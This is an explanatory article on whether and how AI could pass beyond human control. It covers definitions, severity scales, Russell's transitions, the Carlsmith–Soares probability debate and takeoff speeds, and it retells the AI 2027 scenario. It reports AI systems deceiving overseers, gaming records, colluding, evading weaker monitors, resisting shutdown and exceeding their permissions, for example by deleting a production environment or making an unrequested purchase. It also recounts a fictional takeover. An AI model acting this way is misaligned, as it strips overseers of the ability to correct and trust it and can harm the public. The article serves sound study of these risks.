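# Whether AI will pass beyond human control, and by what stages

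## What it would mean for AI to pass beyond human control

In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only through extreme sacrifice, or not at all. Many researchers and heads of AI companies take the possibility seriously, and many of them expect it to come about in stages: people use AI first as a tool, then as an agent that carries out whole jobs, then as a researcher that builds better AI. Others think this path is slow, blocked or wrongly described. The two sides disagree partly about facts and forecasts, and partly because people use the word "control" in different senses.

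### Basic terms

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision. It plans, uses tools such as a web browser, checks the result and tries again. A system that books a flight is an agent, but a chatbot that only lists cheap flights is not. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) generally means a system that matches or exceeds human abilities in every relevant respect, as Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* explains. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

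Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It overlaps with control but is distinct from it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but that people might also control an unaligned one through strong enough safety measures. Alignment is also always to a particular person or group, so a system that does exactly what its developer wants may work against its users or the public.

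The remaining terms describe how fast AI might improve. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion is the rapid, self-reinforcing rise in ability that could follow. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which may be slow or fast, smooth or abrupt. A slow takeoff would give people more time to notice and correct mistakes.

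Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, traces the worry that machines will escape human control to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would overtake them. Alan Turing cited the book around 1951, when he predicted that machines would at some stage take control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism that many later scenarios rely on. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every person at all intellectual work would also design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

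### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science on general-purpose AI, reserves the term "loss of control" for cases in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Under this definition, a criminal gang that commands a powerful AI system has control of it, so any harm the gang does with it is misuse. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a broader definition, which covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even temporarily. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who compared the two definitions for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, observe that the Code's definition, read literally, would include things that already happen.

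Whether a real incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition used. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, said in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already under way. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that his example was the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He has a good case under the Code's definition, but under the Safety Report's he would also have to show that recovery was extremely costly, which is much harder.

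Control can take forms other than literal obedience. Uuk and colleagues borrow a scale of four kinds of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At one end is explicit control, where the system follows orders to the letter. This is unsafe because orders leave out most of what the speaker means, and it is sometimes impossible because no machine can fully obey the order "disobey me". In the two middle kinds, the system applies common sense to its instructions or models what the speaker wants. At the other end is delegated control, where the system acts on its own view of what people would approve, without waiting to be told. Yampolskiy holds that delegating everything this way amounts to losing control. Each step along the scale makes the system better at interpreting people and harder for them to predict. Uuk and colleagues say control is lost when developers can no longer reliably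 predict or steer the system.

AI could pass beyond human control by two routes. In active loss of control, AI systems evade, resist or overpower human oversight. In passive loss of control, no system rebels, but people hand decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. Competition and trust in the results push people to delegate, and the decisions grow too complex or opaque for anyone to check. In an interview for NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, Russell described both routes, a slow one in which people pass more and more of civilisation's work to machines while their own abilities wither, and a fast one in which powerful machines come to treat people as a threat.

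Different ways of losing control call for different remedies. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss. For accidental loss, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt stock trading in a crash, because the trouble stops once something breaks the connection between the systems. For adversarial loss, he recommends measures that people can escalate step by step, because an adversary adapts.

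Research has focused mostly on active loss of control. The Safety Report's chapter on loss of control covers only active loss. Uuk and colleagues leave passive loss out of their review of the evidence, and Stix and colleagues set aside human disempowerment as too uncertain for their method. Claims that the evidence for "loss of control" is weak or strong therefore usually concern only active loss.

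### Three degrees

A definition alone does not separate a nuisance from a catastrophe, so Stix and colleagues sort cases by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started, including the difficulty of stopping the AI system that caused it. They compare persistence to the difficulty of stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, as distinct from setting the fallen pieces upright again.

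The mildest degree is deviation, in which an AI system does something its user did not want and causes some harm or inconvenience, but people stop it with little trouble. For example, OpenAI's agent Operator once bought something without asking, although its user had told it only to find the cheapest option.

Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people eventually contain it. An ordinary person might arrive at a hospital whose staff can no longer control its computers. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues place in this category, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow drastically, people take systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery takes a long time.

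Strict loss of control is total and permanent. Stix and colleagues have existential catastrophes in mind, with human extinction as the clearest case. They also mention a nuclear winter followed by a prolonged collapse of agriculture.

Stix and colleagues set the border between deviation and bounded loss of control at a cost of about $1.4 billion. They started from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and adjusted that figure for inflation. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. They classed eight as bounded and four as strict. Since none fell below the border, they conclude that deviation should not count as loss of control.

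That conclusion is less certain than the sorting itself. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, more than twenty times the $1.4 billion threshold. A $10 billion threshold would fit the scenarios equally well, so the literature gives no particular reason to prefer the lower figure. People who write about loss of control also tend to write about disasters, which may be the only reason small cases are absent.

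A second difficulty is that Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, because they found no good way to price the two separately. Every scenario therefore falls on the diagonal of their two-axis chart, which has no place for a program that does almost nothing but that nobody can remove from a million home computers. A five-level scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* gives persistence more weight, because the step from the third level to the fourth depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening.

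### Losing control when no AI gains it

These definitions treat control as something people have over an AI system. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, disagree with this starting point and define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They think people care about controlling machines mainly because it helps them get food, shelter, company and work that goes well. Control over one thing may not be enough to achieve such goals, just as a farmer with a fine harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry.

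Control requires four things. The person or group in control must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working control loop, which means they can sense what is going on, decide what to do and intervene. They need enough capacity and range of response to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, calls requisite variety. And the goals of an organisation's different parts must be compatible enough that the parts do not defeat one another.

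An imaginary town office pays housing benefit and receives 200 claims a day. When applicants start using AI agents to write and file their claims, the number rises to 10,000. The staff cannot read them all, so the office no longer has requisite variety. Some of the claims are invented, which makes the manager's figures wrong, so the control loop fails at its first step, sensing. Before long the office is paying the wrong people and cannot tell which ones. It has lost control of its sole function, even though no AI system has taken it over and each agent did what its owner asked.

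Chin and colleagues argue that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. Disruption is enough, and it does not require anything close to superintelligence. Conversely, people might keep what they care about even without direct control over an AI system, provided they can still set their goals and reach them.

An obvious objection is that the definition covers too much. A flood or a badly run ministry can also stop people from reaching their goals, and Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. Without a further test of severity and persistence, we can't use their definition to tell which losses deserve alarm. It is still a useful correction, because a definition based only on whether machines obey would exclude passive loss of control altogether, including the case of the benefit office, where every machine obeyed.

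### Why the threshold is a relation

Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A clerk may lose control of a file while the department keeps control of the budget. The control threshold, the point after which people can no longer correct or stop AI, is also relative, because it does not depend on a system's intelligence alone. The Safety Report names three conditions for loss of control: the system must have the necessary abilities, it must have a propensity to use them against human control, and people must have deployed it where it has, or can gain, the opportunity to do so.

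The threshold is a comparison between what a system can do with the access it has before anyone notices and reacts, and what the people around it can prevent or undo. Suppose two companies use the same coding agent. In the first, the agent may only propose changes, an engineer approves each one, and backups sit on a machine that the agent cannot reach. In the second, the agent has full rights over the live system and nobody reviews its work. Both agents conclude that the quickest way to fix a bug is to delete everything and start again. The engineer at the first company rejects the proposal, but at the second company the agent carries it out and causes an outage. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to the second, in which a coding agent doing a routine repair at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 deleted and rebuilt a production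 environment, causing a 13-hour outage.

Countries differ in the same way. Russell has imagined AI systems spreading through the internet to stop people from switching them off. Shutting the internet down to regain control would cost tens of trillions of dollars, he told an audience, according to the Hindustan Times report, and thousands or even millions of people might die as supply chains collapsed. The harm depends on how much a society relies on the network. A country that can't run its hospitals and food deliveries offline for a month may have to negotiate with an AI system that a better-prepared country could disconnect. Gruetzemacher bases his proposals on this point. Physical shutdown switches for power plants, which only people can operate, and cryptographic locks built into the hardware of autonomous systems could move a case from "impossible" to "extremely costly" without any change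 to the AI system.

Human control over AI can also weaken without the introduction of a new AI system. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners in security, intelligence and AI safety and found that human oversight declines as agents prove useful. Operators read the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have already done, and unintentionally give up authority.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a new risk or duty begins. It is only a rough guide to control, because evaluators measure a model's ability in a test, and control also depends on how the model is used and guarded. A model above the threshold may remain harmless if the defences around it are good, and a model below it may do great damage if the company using it is careless.

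Researchers disagree about how well defences can hold against more capable AI. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant them more access, which would weaken an institution's defences as the systems' abilities grew. Gruetzemacher argues that even a superintelligence cannot get around physical and mathematical limits, so people should base their safeguards on those limits. This can't yet be tested, because no superintelligence exists. His argument looks strongest for physical safeguards, such as a manual switch at a power plant, and weakest where a safeguard depends on a person who can be persuaded.

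### Russell's two transitions

If the threshold moves with people's defences, then the time they spend preparing matters. Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* quotes a podcast interview in which Russell describes a "loss-of-control transition", after which people no longer have a say in what happens. Russell says an earlier transition, which is much harder to perceive, occurs when the time left until control is lost becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. For him, that problem is how people can keep power over systems more powerful than themselves.

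Suppose that researchers need eight more years to solve the problem and that AI will pass beyond control in three. Daily life still looks normal, but the earlier transition has already happened, because on the present course the solution will arrive five years too late. People could still close the gap by delaying the loss of control for five years while research continues at its current pace, or by doing eight years of research in three, about 2.7 times the current pace. They could also combine the two. With a two-year delay, for example, research would have to go 1.6 times as fast.

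Losing control may be final, but a long enough delay or a lucky breakthrough can reverse the earlier transition, which occurs when the time needed to solve the control problem exceeds the time left before control is lost. People can't observe this transition directly, because both lengths of time lie in the future and can only be estimated. If the control problem has no solution, the time needed is infinite and the earlier transition has already happened, however fast AI advances.

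"Most of the people I talk to say we have already passed that point," Russell says. This is a second-hand report of opinion. He doesn't say who these people are, how many there are, or what figures they had in mind for either length of time. People who talk to a well-known critic of the AI race are also more likely than others to share his fears; the Safety Report, which drew on a wider range of experts, found some who consider loss of control implausible. But Russell's circle includes company leaders, who by his own account see more of the newest systems than he does. The people he cites were also not reacting to the Hugging Face break-in. *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, by his interviewer, Gilman, indicates that the two men spoke in June 2026, the month before the break-in.

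The remark is a useful sign of the mood among well-placed people who worry about AI, but it cannot show that the point has passed. It gives even less support to the claim, in the headline of the interview in Gardels's magazine, that AI has entered the loss-of-control transition. In the words quoted, Russell speaks of that transition as still to come. A proper test would ask a defined group of experts how many years are left and how many are needed, then count how many of them think fewer years are left than are needed.

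## The staged path and the assumptions it needs

How long people have to prepare depends on the route by which AI passes beyond their control. The route that researchers and company leaders describe most often has five stages:

1. AI is an assistant. It answers questions and drafts text, and a person decides what to do with the result.
2. AI is an agent in ordinary work. It does whole jobs in offices and software companies, and people check the outcome more than the steps.
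3. AI is the main worker in AI research. It designs and runs most of the experiments that lead to the next generation of AI.
4. AI is superintelligent.
5. People can no longer correct or stop it.

This list combines accounts that divide the path differently. In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), divides it by calendar year, with agents that do real cognitive work in 2025, systems that probably find new insights in 2026, and perhaps robots that do tasks in the physical world in 2027. The scenario *AI 2027* splits the research stage into several smaller stages. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) focuses instead on ordinary work. In the catastrophe he considers most likely, AI systems already run factories and investment firms and write most of the world's code before anything bad happens.

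### Six assumptions

The staged path leads to loss of control only if six assumptions hold. For each assumption, the table gives a short name, the evidence that would show it is false, and whether AI could still pass beyond human control abruptly, without the stages, if the assumption is false.

| Assumption | What would show it false | Does an abrupt path need it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps: society has time to use one generation of AI before the next arrives | A system goes straight from too weak to matter to too strong to stop, or new generations arrive faster than institutions can respond | No |
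| Adoption: people put each generation to work | For many years, firms and governments keep capable systems out of important work because of cost, errors or law | No |
| Automated research: AI can take over AI research, and the gains compound | AI does most of the research, but progress does not speed up because experiments, chips or data hold it back | Often, but not always |
| Alignment lag: the ability to align AI falls behind AI's other abilities | Outside checks confirm that systems more capable than their overseers still pursue the intended goals | Yes |
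| Competition: rivalry keeps developers from stopping | The leading developers stop for years and nobody overtakes them | Yes |
| Irreversibility: people cannot undo the loss | People regain control of a highly capable system that had escaped it, at a bearable cost | Yes |

Only the staged version assumes small steps and adoption. If either assumption is wrong, so is the staged version, but people may be no safer, because an AI system that nobody outside a laboratory has used could still escape. If the assumption of alignment lag or irreversibility is wrong, that would be much better news, because it would remove the danger from the abrupt version as well.

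The list would be different for passive loss of control. People can't come to depend on systems they don't use, so adoption becomes essential. Alignment lag becomes less important, because no system has to disobey.

Some of these tests are also easy to misread. If a developer pauses for a month while its rivals carry on, then hurries to catch up, the pause does not disprove competitive pressure. Engineers who shut down a clumsy agent have not shown that they could recover from the actions of a more skilful one.

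### How the odds multiply

A path that depends on six assumptions cannot be more likely than the least likely of them, and is usually much less likely. If each assumption has a 70% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12%. If they all hold or all fail together, the chance is 70%.

The real figure depends on what the assumptions have in common. Suppose that two kinds of world are equally likely. In one, AI progress is easy and institutions are weak, so each assumption has a 95% chance of holding. In the other, each has a 45% chance. Each assumption still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all six hold is now about 37%. If the first five hold, the chance of the sixth rises to about 94%, because five successes are strong evidence of being in the first kind of world.

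None of these figures is the total chance of losing control, because control could also be lost in other ways. Suppose the four assumptions that do not depend on stages were enough by themselves, and each had an independent 70% chance of being true. The total chance would then be 24%, and the staged path would account for only half of it. Doubts about the stages should therefore lower a forecaster's confidence in the staged path more than they lower the estimate of the danger.

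Joseph Carlsmith made a well-known calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He has since joined the AI company Anthropic. He estimated how likely misaligned AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the potential value of humanity's future. His argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

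Carlsmith's six premises differ from the six assumptions of the staged path. They cover incentives, the difficulty of alignment and the failure of correction, but do not require small steps or AI that improves itself. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the estimates to get a probability of about 5% that all six are true. Using his lowest and highest plausible inputs, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

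Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought 5% was far too low. MIRI expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave his own quick figures for the same premises.

| Premise, supposing the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
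| By 2070, developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% |
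| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% |

Soares also objected that the method invites the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people give each step a middling probability because they like to sound reasonably uncertain. With *n* steps at about 50% each, the product is about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. Three steps give 12.5% and six give about 1.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman relays a blunter form of the charge, in which a motivated sceptic adds stages until almost anything looks impossible. Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, had used Kaufman's own estimate of the odds that cryonics would work as an egregious example.

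The same method can also make survival look unlikely. Soares imagined someone who thinks that to survive, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent, safety-minded research culture (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival, so the answer depends partly on which outcome is assumed to require every condition to hold.

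Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. His report warned that people may rate the later premises too low because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. It also described the 5% as a lower bound, because catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. In a reply published with Soares's comments, he added that some claims are unlikely because they require many things to happen, such as someone being struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after winning the lottery. When one hidden cause drives several steps, he would make that cause a separate premise.

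Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so any error must be in the probabilities or in treating an optional step as necessary. Soares and Carlsmith seem to disagree mostly about AI rather than the number of premises. Soares got 77% from a three-premise version of the argument and 69% from the six-premise version, a small difference compared with the gap between his estimates and Carlsmith's, though he may have avoided the fallacy because he knew about it. Replacing only Carlsmith's two 40% estimates, on the difficulty of alignment and on whether the damage grows into total disempowerment, with Soares's raises the product from 5% to about 27%.

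### Smooth or abrupt takeoff

Researchers have disputed the small-steps assumption since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky online. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which inventions built on one another over decades or centuries.

In 2018 Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, also records his companion version, in which an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9% a year, in four years about 19%, in two years about 41%, and in one year 100%. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, world output takes about 23 years to double.

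The term "slow takeoff" is misleading. Suppose that human workers' output grows by 3% a year, AI's output triples every year, and AI can replace human work perfectly. When AI produces as much as people do, world output has more than doubled over the previous four years, and it doubles again in the next year. By Christiano's test, this is a slow takeoff, although AI's share of world output rises from about 1% to about 74% in five years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would call it moderate. In his scheme, which AI Impacts also gives, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

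Christiano argues that takeoff will be slow because someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, and the slightly worse one will already transform the economy and the military balance. Answering Christiano's essay in their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky accepted that forerunners nearly always exist but denied that they must have nearly the same effect. The first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it went critical, but it produced no useful power at that point. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design, but they have not built spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

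Christiano had already discussed the chimpanzees, arguing that evolution never selected them for being useful at science or engineering. AI developers work on usefulness directly, so he expected it to improve more evenly. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano had explained away the one known case without showing that AI will be different. He argued that a fairly small genetic change produced humans, who could master nuclear physics even though evolution had not selected them for it. He thinks AI researchers could come across a similarly general design before weaker systems have got past regulation and spread through the economy.

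Yudkowsky's argument about concealment bears most directly on rehearsal. An AI system that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it if it didn't. A slightly better system that could hide everything would have reason to misbehave. A small gain in ability would completely change the system's behaviour, and years of experience with the weaker system would have shown the operators only good conduct.

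Soares similarly believes that few systems will be able to cause a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone, so developers may pass through that range in a weekend and never get a large, survivable warning. Carlsmith finds the general argument less convincing, because a weak version of a technology is often useful and improves gradually. Early aeroplanes, for example, flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time before one could cross the Atlantic. He also expects people to spend years working with systems capable enough for them to learn about the real problem, and developers to make many limited deployments that they can withdraw.

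MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) supports the abrupt view with the example of the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against a human professional to never losing one against the best. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI concludes that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long.

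Go is good evidence that AI progress need not stop at human ability, but weaker evidence about the economy or AI research. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and immediately learn who won each one, whereas a new drug or a military plan can't be judged as quickly or with as much certainty. MIRI also expects weak AI systems to be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. Such systems could automate parts of many jobs long before they mastered all of them, which would make the early stages more gradual.

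So far, the early stages have fit Christiano's account better. By mid-2025, according to Altman, hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day, so weak AI was useful enough to spread. Yudkowsky had conceded in 2021 that the methods then in use leaned somewhat toward Christiano's account. The last stages remain open, and Christiano's test may not settle them in time. A four-year doubling of world output would show in advance that takeoff was slow by his definition. But Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, so if he is right, there will be no warning in the economic figures.

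The two camps also disagree about dates. Astral Codex Ten's discussion of researcher Tom Davidson's work on takeoff notes that slow takeoff is in one sense faster, because AI is more capable at every point before superintelligence. This is true if superintelligence arrives on the same date either way. Yudkowsky objects that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, which would leave more years to prepare.

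### Whether stages give people time to adapt

"Singularity" means a period when technology exceeds human abilities and changes life beyond recognition. Fortune (2026) credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil with helping to popularise the term in a 2005 book, in which he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman thinks the change will feel manageable to those who live through it, because progress is "one smooth curve" and people soon take each new wonder for granted. He writes that jobs will disappear but people will find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution.

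OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment rests on a similar idea. The company releases successive generations of AI to the public instead of developing one very powerful system in secret and releasing it at the end. Each release exposes faults while the systems are still weak enough for people to survive those faults, and it gives users and governments something concrete to respond to. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the strongest case its authors could find for a view they associate with OpenAI, that AGI should come soon but through a slow and continuous takeoff. They found the case stronger than they had expected.

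Carlsmith's report describes how societies could learn from incidents such as an AI system stealing money or seizing infrastructure. Companies might recall products, legislators might tighten the law, and governments might agree to ban certain systems. There are precedents. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after well-publicised accidents, and societies have largely refrained from cloning people. If AI's abilities grow gradually, these responses could accumulate and prevent a catastrophe.

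People would still have to keep pace with AI. Suppose a hospital needs two years to test an AI system, train its staff and write rules for its use. If a new generation arrives every five years, the rules will last three years before they need revising. If one arrives every six months, the rules will be four generations out of date on the day they take effect. Altman himself suggests that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. The industrial revolution unfolded over generations, so it is poor evidence that people could adapt at that speed.

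The hopeful reading also needs alignment to succeed. Altman proposes solving alignment first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman's essay tries to reassure readers when the default outcome is clearly not fine. People can get used to a technology without being able to control it, so the smooth curve does not refute his objection.

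Christiano expects smoother progress than Yudkowsky does, but he explains how experience could mislead people even if progress is smooth. Suppose an AI system alters the records people use to judge its work, and its developers catch this and penalise it. Further training may teach the system to leave the records alone, or to alter them only when nobody will find out. Christiano says it is unclear which lesson the system will learn, and the developers would see records that look clean in both cases. He is still fairly optimistic about detection, and thinks that if the problem is real, experiments will probably give clear evidence of it in advance.

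Widespread use also makes it more dangerous for the experiments to miss something. Christiano judged in 2023 that people would probably be all right if every system built with deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, turned against them at once. He thinks a united attempt to disempower humanity would quite likely succeed later, when AI systems run data centres and police other AI systems. He expects AI to reach that position even in his optimistic futures, so people would need good reasons to trust the systems before then.

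## Written scenarios, stage by stage

Several groups have written the path to superintelligence as a scenario, a dated story about companies, governments and AI systems, to make arguments about whether takeoff will be smooth or abrupt more concrete. A forecast gives the probability of an event, for example a 30% chance that AI will do all of a company's coding by the end of 2028, whereas a scenario shows how each step in one course of events could lead to the next. Writing a scenario requires deciding who could stop a dangerous system and why they don't, which a general argument can leave out.

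Detail makes a scenario easier to test. A prediction that the leading AI company will have annualised revenue of $18 billion by late 2025 can be checked, while a prediction that AI will change the economy is too vague to refute. But each added detail also makes the scenario as a whole less likely to be true, because that detail must also hold, like each assumption of the staged path.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes how to use a story that is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. The forecaster later checks whether events are roughly following the story. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast they are moving compared with the story and adjusts the remaining dates. This method works well when the story gets the timing wrong, but badly when it gets the order of events wrong. For example, if a government nationalised the leading companies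 in a story's second year, the speed of the first year would be a poor guide to the third.

### AI 2027

The best-known scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Its authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. They aimed to predict accurately, and considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later.

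The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2025, AI agents can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but they are unreliable and few people use them. Specialised coding agents begin to change programmers' work with little public attention. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, because the company that automates most of its research will pull ahead. Each of its systems then helps build the next.

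| System | Date in the story | Ability | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | Codes well, fails at long tasks | 1.5 times, later 2 | The public |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Nearly matches top experts at designing and running experiments | 3 times | OpenBrain staff and a few dozen officials |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Codes better than any person | 4 times, 10 by June | OpenBrain; the public gets a weaker version in July |
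| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Does AI research better than any person | About 50 times | OpenBrain |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Far exceeds the best human AI researchers | About 250 times | OpenBrain, then senior officials; the public in 2028 |

The speeds in the table are for progress in algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into ability. Better algorithms account for about half of normal AI progress. The rest comes from extra computing power, which AI does not speed up in the story, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithms raises overall progress only about fivefold. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. But algorithmic progress only quadruples, because the company still needs scarce chips for its experiments and gains less and less from extra coding.

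Society gets much less time with each system than OpenBrain does. In late 2026, junior programmers struggle to find work and 10,000 people protest in Washington. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, partly because tests show that it could copy itself to outside computers and evade detection if it tried. Chinese spies steal it in February 2027, which makes American officials more reluctant to slow down. The public gets nothing stronger than Agent-1 from OpenBrain until July, when the company releases Agent-3-mini. Companies almost stop hiring new programmers, and one in ten Americans considers an AI a close friend.

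By then, OpenBrain is losing its ability to check its systems. Agent-3 reasons in long strings of numbers, which AI 2027 calls "neuralese", instead of English sentences. This lets it carry a thousand times more information from one step to the next, but researchers can no longer read its reasoning. People need several days to check what it does in one day. OpenBrain uses Agent-2 to help monitor Agent-3, and later Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4, so the monitor is always weaker than the system it watches.

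Training makes this worse because it rewards honesty only where someone can check the answer, and elsewhere rewards answers that look good. Agent-3 learns to please its overseers but does not plot against them. Agent-4's goals are to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it will deceive OpenBrain to achieve them. Its task is to build its successor, which it plans to align to itself.

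Agent-3 finds the first signs when it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4. Some of the copies get better at alignment research, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes, detectors that researchers train on a model's internal activity, also suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and takeover. But probes give false alarms, and no single finding is proof. Agent-4 already runs much of OpenBrain's daily work, including its cybersecurity.

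AI 2027 acknowledges that much of this depends on neuralese. It reports no known case of a leading company adopting neuralese in its best models. It also says that if AI systems still reasoned mostly in faithful English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would probably be different and more hopeful.

### The vote on Agent-4

In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 inside the company or go back to a weaker system that people can understand. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind.

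In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the committee votes 6–4 to continue in the "race" ending and 6–4 to slow down in the "slowdown" ending, so humanity's fate depends on how two members vote.

After the vote to race, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs go away, because Agent-4 has become more careful. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect it and gather power for it. OpenBrain still has older systems monitor Agent-5, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are too weak to catch it, and Agent-4 is colluding with it. Agent-5 then wins more authority through ordinary office politics and lobbying. It gives officials better advice than anyone else can and keeps alarming evidence from them. China, afraid of both American power and misaligned AI, offers large concessions for a pause, but the US president refuses because America is winning.

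In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of controlling their future. By then, leading members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military commanders talk directly to Agent-5, while the public has only older systems and a growing range of products that Agent-5 has designed. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-5 to the public until 2028, so people lose control through its adoption by one company and one government, before mass adoption begins.

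The first openly hostile act comes in mid-2030, about two and a half years after people lose control. Before then, robots build factories in special economic zones, and by the end of 2028 the factories are producing a million new robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems arrange a sham peace and merge into a single successor. The successor then releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone at once, and drones hunt down the survivors. The loss of control is active, because AI systems deceive and finally kill people, but for most of those years they advance by persuading people to delegate. In December 2027, officials could probably still have switched Agent-5 off, but they saw no reason to.

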